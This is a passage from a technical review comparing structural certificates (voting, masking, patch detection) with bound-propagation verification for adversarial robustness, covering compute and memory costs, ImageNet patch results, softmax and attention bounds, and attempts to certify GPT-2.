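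Hiding words gives a structural certificate against an attacker who can change only a few words but can choose any replacements. *RanMASK* works this way, and *MaskPure* (2024) reports results for it on AG News, a collection of news stories sorted by topic. With 90% of the words hidden, RanMASK was 91.1% accurate, and its median certificate covered five changed words. These figures can't be compared with the IBP results, because IBP certified against an attacker who can change any number of words but must choose each replacement from a short list.

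### Where each proof loses

Certified training removes most of the slack in the bounds but greatly reduces clean accuracy. On MNIST, the IBP networks withstood a patch attack on 66.1% of images and were certified robust on 62.0%. The large CIFAR-10 network reaches a clean accuracy of about 89% with ordinary training, but only 47.8% with certified training against 5 by 5 patches.

A plausible explanation is that slack accumulates from layer to layer, so this kind of training favours simple functions. Simple functions are good enough for digits. Of the three small networks, the one with a single hidden layer certified the most MNIST images but the fewest CIFAR-10 images, 18.8% compared with 25.0% for a network with four convolutional layers.

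Voting keeps more of the accuracy but leaves many correct answers without a certificate. An ordinary ResNet-18 classifies 93.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and column voting with a modified version gets 83.8% right. But 26 of those percentage points have no certificate, partly because the proof assumes that the attacker controls every affected vote. This assumption may be too pessimistic. Against sparse attacks, Levine and Feizi's MNIST classifier had a median certificate of eight pixels, but the attack they tried needed a median of 31 pixels to succeed. A stronger attack might need fewer, so this pessimism may explain only part of the gap.

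Column voting probably did worse on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 because a two-pixel column shows little of a digit, whereas a four-pixel column of a photograph still contains useful colours and textures. The assumption of hostile votes does not explain the difference, because it applies to a slightly larger share of the votes on CIFAR-10, where a 5-pixel patch affects 8 of the 32 columns, compared with 6 of the 28 on MNIST.

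All of these explanations are inferences. The experiments changed the network, the training and the proof together, so they can't show how much each contributed.

### What a modern comparison would need

No direct comparison of the two kinds of certificate appears to have been published since 2025 for any of these attacks. Each kind has developed on its own benchmarks. Melis and colleagues note that IBP is at the core of all the recent leading certified training methods, but researchers mostly compare these methods on l-infinity perturbations, which vote counts can't certify. Researchers compare recent patch defences such as MRCert mainly with other structural defences.

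Work on text has turned towards smoothing. *CERT-ED* (2024) deletes random words so that its certificates also cover insertions and deletions, and *CluCERT* (2025) applies masking and replacement to large language models. Low accuracy under such noise is still a problem when the attacker can change words anywhere. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026), a corruption rate of 25% across the whole prompt cut a classifier's accuracy from 100% to 32%. Accuracy was 95% when the noise affected only text added at the end.

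Column voting's 27-point lead on CIFAR-10 is therefore a lead over IBP training as it was done in 2020. Newer training methods might narrow it, but there is some reason to doubt that. Against l-infinity perturbations, they have helped much more at a radius of 2/255 than at 8/255, and a patch attack can set every pixel it covers to any value.

A fair comparison would have to use the best current methods on both sides, which are recent certified training with branch and bound for bound propagation, and a vision transformer with BagCert's position-by-position test for structural certificates. Both would have to face the same attacker, including patches of several shapes, with the same definition of a changed pixel and the same substitution list. Both would also have to be tuned with equal effort, on images outside the test set. Kaulen and colleagues tune certified training for clean and certified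 accuracy together, which allows a comparison of whole trade-off curves instead of one chosen network from each side.

It would also help to certify one BagCert model twice, first by counting votes and then with the interval bounds on affected votes that Metzen and Yatsura suggested. Since the training and architecture would be the same, any additional certificates from the second method would show how many are lost on that network by assuming that affected votes are hostile.

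## Why structural certificates reach large models more easily

The retrieval defence described earlier certified answers from Mistral-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, while the vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition have fewer than 80,000. A certificate for a large model must be practical to compute, tight enough to succeed in a deep network, and obtainable without losing too much accuracy. Structural methods avoid the problem of depth entirely, but they need extra predictions, which add computation, and they hide pixels from the model, which can reduce accuracy. Bound propagation faces all three difficulties, and they get worse as networks grow.

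### Counting predictions

A structural verifier runs the network a fixed number of times and then counts the answers. The sizes of the image, patch and masks determine the number of runs. A network with twice as many parameters takes roughly twice as long per run, but the number of runs and the proof stay the same.

Counting the labels takes very little computation or memory. When Zhou and colleagues tested CostCert, they ran the vision transformer on a GPU cluster, saved the predicted labels, and computed the certificates later on a different machine. For column voting on an image 224 pixels wide, the proof needs 224 labels, which fit in less than a kilobyte.

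PatchCleanser needs more, 666 predictions for 36 masks, because it checks them in pairs. *CertMask* avoids the pairs by covering every possible patch with several masks. For an image of width L, a patch of width p and masks of width M, covering each patch a times horizontally and b times vertically takes

$$\left\lceil \frac{aL}{M-p} \right\rceil \cdot \left\lceil \frac{bL}{M-p} \right\rceil \ \text{masks}.$$

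With L = 224, p = 32, M = 64 and sixfold coverage (a = 2 and b = 3), CertMask needs 14 × 21 = 294 predictions, less than half of PatchCleanser's 666. Smaller masks hide less of the image and increase this difference. With masks 48 pixels wide, PatchCleanser needs 144 masks and 10,440 predictions, while CertMask needs 1,176 predictions.

These figures are for certification. In everyday use, PatchCleanser stops after its first 36 predictions if they all agree, as they do on most easy images, while CertMask always makes all 294.

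CertMask's guarantee also seems to need an assumption about how attacks affect predictions from masks that don't cover the patch. If the predictions disagree and one class appears exactly as many times as the coverage number, CertMask returns that class, because the six masks covering the patch are supposed to reveal the true label. But if an attack changes exactly six of the other predictions to one wrong class and leaves the rest correct, that class appears six times, and CertMask returns it. PatchCleanser doesn't need this assumption, because its second round tests each minority label. CertMask's reported gains over PatchCleanser, of up to 13.4 points in certified accuracy, depend on the assumption.

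The table compares the work needed to certify one 224 by 224 image against a 32 by 32 patch.

| Method | Work per image |
|---|---|
| BagCert | 1 prediction |
| Column voting | 224 predictions |
| CertMask, 64-pixel masks | 294 predictions |
| PatchCleanser, 64-pixel masks | 666 predictions |
| IBP, one box per patch position | 37,249 boxes |

Each IBP box takes about as much computation as two predictions, one for the centres and one for the radii, so the last row takes about as much as 74,500 predictions. Structural methods can also require a lot of computation. With 36 masks, for example, MRCert may need 58,905 sets of four.

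### Patches on ImageNet

A proof that ignores the weights does not loosen as the network gets deeper. With 19-pixel columns, a 32-pixel patch affects 50 of the 224 votes whether the base classifier has ten layers or a hundred. A more accurate base classifier gives the correct class more votes, so structural certificates tend to benefit from larger models.

Results on ImageNet have improved accordingly. The table gives percentages for patches that cover about 2% of the picture. The last three rows repeat the 2026 results of Zhou and colleagues for comparison.

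| Defence | Base classifier | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column voting (2020) | Convolutional | – | 13.9 |
| BagCert | Convolutional | – | 22.9 |
| PatchCleanser | Vision transformer | 83.9 | 62.1 |
| Voting half of CrossCert | Vision transformer | 71.4 | 41.2 |
| PatchCURE | Vision transformer | 81.4 | 53.4 |
| MRCert | Vision transformer | 81.3 | 39.5 |

The certified accuracy of voting methods rose from 13.9% to 41.2% with much the same counting argument, mainly because transformers classify narrow columns better than convolutional networks do. PatchCleanser improved the most, because it hides much less of each image. Its clean accuracy of 83.9% is within the usual range for undefended ImageNet classifiers, so masking lowers a large model's accuracy only slightly.

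The newer defences in the table do not certify more clean images than PatchCleanser. PatchCURE gives up some certified accuracy for speed, and MRCert gives up more to certify images after an attack. At least for patches of this size, recent work has concentrated on how much compute a certificate takes and when it applies.

Structural certificates can be applied to a new architecture without new mathematics. CertMask's experiments used a ResNet, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, and ResMLP, which has neither convolutions nor attention. ViT-B/16 has about 86 million parameters, over a thousand times as many as the transformers in the verification competition.

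### Detecting a patch without recovering the label

All the figures in the table are for recovery, meaning the system returns the right label despite the patch. Some certificates guarantee only detection, where the system raises a warning if a patch causes a wrong answer. Detection is easier and needs fewer predictions, so its results do not belong in the same ranking.

The simplest certified detector classifies the image once without a mask and once under each mask, and warns if any answers differ. With 36 masks this takes 37 predictions. A clean image is certified if the classifier labels every masked version correctly. If a patch then causes a wrong answer, the classifier still gives the true label under the mask that hides the patch, so the answers differ and the detector warns. The detector needs no second round because it doesn't have to work out which answer is right.

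This detector cannot certify an image if even one mask leads to a wrong label. Suppose the classifier labels a stop sign "speed limit" when a mask hides part of it. An attacker could place a patch in that hidden part that changes all the other predictions to "speed limit". The predictions would then agree, so the detector would not raise an alert.

*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) closes this loophole with HiCert, a method that also uses the classifier's confidence. HiCert warns if the labels differ or if any masked prediction has low confidence. It certifies a clean image if every wrong masked prediction falls below the confidence threshold. In the stop sign example, suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the wrong prediction has confidence 0.4. The mask that hides the patch gives the same prediction on the attacked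 image as on the clean one, also at 0.4, so the attacked image triggers a warning even though all the labels agree.

On ImageNet with 2% patches, HiCert has a gap of 0.1 percentage points between clean and certified accuracy, compared with 9.1 for an earlier detector called ViP. Almost every image that the classifier gets right therefore has a detection certificate. HiCert can also certify images that the classifier gets wrong, because its guarantee is about warnings, not labels.

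The drawback is that clean images can trigger false alarms. The clean stop sign in the example has a certificate, but it also triggers a warning because one of its masked predictions differs from the rest. As Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, a detector that always warned could certify every image and would be useless. A detection rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the share of clean images that pass without a warning.

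### Time and memory for computed bounds

Exact verification is hard even for plain ReLU networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin trace the proof that it is NP-complete to the 2017 paper on the verifier Reluplex, which showed that these networks can encode 3-SAT. In 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list of clauses like "x or y or not z".

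A small construction shows why a ReLU network can pose this question. Let each variable be an input between 0 and 1, and write "not z" as 1 − z. The network computes

$$\sum_{\text{clauses}} \min(1,\ \text{sum of the clause's three terms}) \;-\; \sum_i \min(x_i,\ 1 - x_i).$$

ReLUs can compute both kinds of minimum. A clause contributes at most 1, and the second sum penalises any input that isn't exactly 0 or 1. With 100 clauses, the output can reach 100 only if some assignment satisfies the formula. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output stays below 100 would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

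Structural certificates don't contradict this result, because they aren't designed to settle the question. If the vote count is too low, the method gives no certificate and does no further search.

Incomplete bounds avoid the exponential search, but linear relaxation still costs more per parameter as a network grows. Take a network with L layers of n neurons. One prediction takes about Ln² multiplications. To bound the n neurons of a single layer, CROWN carries n lists of n coefficients back through every earlier layer, at n³ multiplications for each. Over all layers, the total relative to one prediction is about

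$$\frac{L(L-1)\,n^3/2}{L\,n^2} = \frac{(L-1)\,n}{2}.$$

For six layers of 256 neurons, this takes as much work as 640 predictions, close to PatchCleanser's 666. For twelve layers of 4,096 neurons, it takes as much as over 22,000 predictions, while PatchCleanser's figure stays at 666. A verifier can save some of this work by skipping neurons whose ReLUs are already known to be stable.

Memory is often the first practical limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured memory use on a test network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons and about 1.07 billion weights. An ordinary prediction for a batch of 2,048 inputs needs roughly 6.4 GB to hold the weights and one value per neuron, while CROWN used 26.8 GB.

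They then used two techniques that developers use to train large models on several GPUs. The first splits the weights and CROWN's coefficients between the GPUs. With two GPUs, peak memory fell to 13.5 GB on each, almost exactly half. But in deeper networks, this version falls back on IBP for some inner bounds, which caused the very large errors described earlier.

The second technique splits only the weights and reassembles each layer's matrix when the calculation reaches it. The bounds are identical to those from a single GPU, and peak memory on wide networks fell by 34% to 39%. The possible saving is limited, though. For d layers of width h on P GPUs, with C coefficient matrices in memory at once, the estimated peak is

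$$h^2\left(\frac{d}{P} + 1 + C\right).$$

Adding GPUs reduces only the first term. With four layers and C = 2, one GPU without splitting needs 6h², and by this estimate each GPU still needs at least 3h² however many are used.

Neither technique removes the main limit on branch and bound, which is the memory needed for slopes. α,β-CROWN stores a separate slope for each neuron, for every subproblem it is working on and every output it is bounding. One network for handwritten digits has about 1.5 MB of weights, but its slopes took up about 1.5 GB when the verifier handled 4,096 subproblems at a time. Splitting that network's weights saved no memory and added about 4 MB of overhead. A larger image classifier had about 95 MB of weights and more than 4 GB of slopes. Smaller batches use less memory but need more rounds to complete the same search. Vorobyov and Ilyushin name splitting the slopes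 as the next step.

### The range of sizes in VNN-COMP 2026

Parameter counts are a poor predictor of difficulty in the annual competition. One benchmark that Ladner and colleagues included in 2026 uses VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its problems allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. Another benchmark uses vision transformers with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters.

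The difficulty of verifying a network depends more on how many values are uncertain than on how many weights it has. In VGG-16's first layer, each filter covers 3 by 3 pixels, so changing one pixel affects at most 9 of the 50,176 positions. The values at all other positions are exact, so the verifier doesn't need to relax anything there. If all 150,528 input values can change, every position is uncertain from the start. A certificate for VGG-16 against a one-pixel change is a real proof about a large network, but it gives little evidence of whether the same verifier could handle a change to the whole image.

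The transformers are hard to verify even though they are small. Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran branch and bound on one with two blocks and about 0.3 MB of weights, and it needed about 1 GB of memory for only 78 subproblems. The competition also allows at most six hours in total for a benchmark, and its largest GPU has 24 GB of memory.

### Why attention is hard to bound

A transformer divides its input into tokens, such as words or image tiles. In an attention layer, each token produces three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for how strongly the first should attend to the second. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer returns the weighted average of the values:

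$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_r e^{s_r}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j.$$

In the networks discussed so far, a layer multiplies uncertain values by known weights, but attention multiplies uncertain values by each other, first in the scores and again in the weighted average. The softmax also makes the tokens depend on one another, since raising one attention weight lowers the others.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) removes the looseness that comes from the softmax itself. Given a range for each score and a fixed number c_j for each token, it finds the exact minimum of Σ a_j c_j, where a_j is the softmax weight on token j. The paper proves that the minimum always occurs with every score at one end of its range. When the tokens are sorted from smallest to largest c_j, the first few scores take their upper limits and the rest take their lower limits. For 49 tokens,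 only 50 combinations need checking instead of 2⁴⁹ (about 560 trillion).

Take three tokens with c = 0, 1 and 4, and let each e^s lie between 1 and 2. The four candidates are:

- no score raised: (0 + 1 + 4)/3 ≈ 1.67
- the first raised: (0 + 1 + 4)/4 = 1.25
- the first two raised: (0 + 2 + 4)/5 = 1.20
- all raised: (0 + 2 + 8)/6 ≈ 1.67

The exact minimum is 1.20. Bounding each weight separately gives a range of 0.2 to 0.5 for every weight, and so a lower bound of 0 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.0. This bound is looser because it uses weights that add up to 0.9, while softmax weights always add up to 1.

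The exact solver helped considerably on small models with one attention layer. The first two rows of the table are for the task of telling handwritten zeros from ones, and the figures are percentages of the images the model classified correctly.

| MNIST task | ε | CROWN | With the exact softmax bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3 | 77.8 |
| 0 or 1, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5 | 92.5 |
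| All ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3 | 12.9 |
| All ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

For comparison, AD-CERT certifies about 94% of MNIST images at an ε of 0.3, which is ten times larger. That network has no attention and was trained to be certifiable, so the gap isn't due to attention alone.

In a synthetic test at ε = 0.02, the method certified 18.0% of cases with 4 tokens, 5.3% with 8, 0.7% with 16 and none with 32 or more. This decline seems to come more from shrinking margins than from loosening bounds. Between 4 and 128 tokens, the average smallest margin that attacks could find fell from about 0.25 to 0.01, while the average gap between that margin and the certified one grew only from 0.46 to 0.54. The bounds were already too loose at 4 tokens to certify most cases.

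Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no sound method can do better if it knows only c and a separate range for each score. To improve further, a method must use the relations between scores, which the separate ranges don't include.

Attention scores are sums of products, and linear bounds fit products badly. Suppose a query value q and a key value k both lie between −1 and 1. Their product is 1 at the opposite corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so any linear upper bound must be at least 1 at the midpoint, q = k = 0, where the product is 0. The planes 1 + q − k and 1 − q + k are both upper bounds that equal 1 at the midpoint. At q = 1 and k = −1, where the product is −1, the first plane gives 3 and the second gives −1.

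Earlier transformer verifiers always used the same one of these two planes, A and B. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses the lower of the two at each point. This equals A − ReLU(A − B), so a verifier can relax it with the adjustable slopes it already uses for ordinary ReLUs. In 1,400 tests on ten language classifiers, some based on the compact model TinyBERT, this gave tighter results in most cases but took longer.

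### Attempts at GPT-2

GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, is the largest standard transformer for which these researchers report detailed results. It has 12 blocks with 12 attention heads each, and each head has its own set of queries, keys and values.

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) studies attention heads one at a time and proves that the products of queries and keys, not the softmax, make it hard to find the exact worst case. If the query is fixed, an efficient algorithm finds it. If the query can also vary and every token lies in a box, the problem is NP-hard even with only two tokens. This is consistent with the results for Vertex-Softmax, where a fast, exact solution for the softmax still left loose bounds.

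Ataei also explains why better slopes can't make bound propagation work here. Bound propagation bounds each operation separately and adds up the worst cases, even when no single input can cause them all. Suppose an attacker can change d numbers by amounts whose squares add up to at most ρ². Any one square can reach ρ², so a method that bounds each square separately allows dρ² for the sum. Layer normalisation, a standard step in transformers that rescales each token by the spread of its values, contains a sum of this kind. In GPT-2 small, the overestimate is a factor of 767.

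Ataei's method uses semidefinite programming, which bounds the terms jointly. On individual heads, CROWN's bounds overshot the worst case by about 4.5 times as much as Ataei's when the query was fixed, and by 8 to 22 times as much when it varied. CROWN took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per case, while Ataei's method took a median of 10 to 22 seconds, and over six minutes for later tokens with a varying query. On the curved part of a whole GPT-2 block (what remains after subtracting the block's best linear approximation), CROWN's bounds were typically more than 100 times too large. Ataei's certificates are proofs about one head's output under small changes to its input tokens, and extending them through twelve blocks is an open problem.

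In a more ambitious attempt, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report certificates for GPT-2's next-word predictions in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*. They approximate the entire network by a linear function around the given input and add an allowance for the approximation error. They check directly that none of the 20 most likely next tokens can overtake the top-scoring one, and they bound how far the scores of the remaining 50,000 or so can move.

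| ε | Reported as certified | Unchanged by attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 98% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 92% | 96% |
| 0.002 | 40% | 90% |

Each row covers 50 inputs. The attacker perturbs the word embeddings. At an ε of 0.001 to 0.002, the change is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the results don't cover replacing even one word.

The more serious problem is that these certificates are not proofs. Zhang and colleagues estimate the allowance for error from random samples, then multiply it by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, an attack changed the network's answers on two certified inputs. A factor of 2 removed these two failures, but surviving further attacks doesn't prove that the allowance is large enough. They also give a strict formula for the allowance. On the third layer of a toy network, the formula's result was about 2,000 times larger than the sampled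 estimate, so using it would leave few certificates in practice.

Their results for GPT-2's first attention layer, which they describe as fully analytical, also contain a contradiction. One property is that chosen tokens keep at least a certain share of the attention. At ε = 0.005, the method certified this property in 85.4% of cases, but the property held under attack in only 44.8%. At least 40% of the cases therefore had both a certificate and a successful attack, so the verifier or the test must be wrong. This work provides no strict proof about GPT-2's choice of next word.

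### Is size the obstacle?

The largest examples suggest that size alone is not what limits bound propagation, so more computing power may not close the gap with structural certificates. CROWN processed a network with more than a billion weights on one GPU, but the network had only one hidden layer, and the test measured memory, not certified accuracy. LipNeXt, which was built for certification, has up to two billion parameters and needs only one forward pass per image.

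Transformers with 75,000 parameters are still hard for the best general verifiers to handle because they combine depth, multiplication of uncertain values, and weights chosen without verification in mind. More GPUs shorten the run and reduce the memory each GPU needs, but they don't tighten a bound that adds up worst cases that can't occur together. Branching can tighten the bound, but the computation required may grow exponentially.

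To get a weight-based certificate for a large model, developers have to design and train the model for it, and on ImageNet this has so far made models much less accurate. Voting and masking can use an existing model, perhaps with some extra training on partly hidden images. They certify only that the final answer stays the same when changes are confined to a small part of the input, which avoids the difficult problem of working out how the model reacts to a small change.

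The guarantee applies to the whole system that hides pixels and combines the answers, and it covers only predictions made through that system. The large model itself gains no robustness. A vision transformer inside a voting system may change its answer on every column that the patch touches, and the same transformer used alone on the full image has no certificate.
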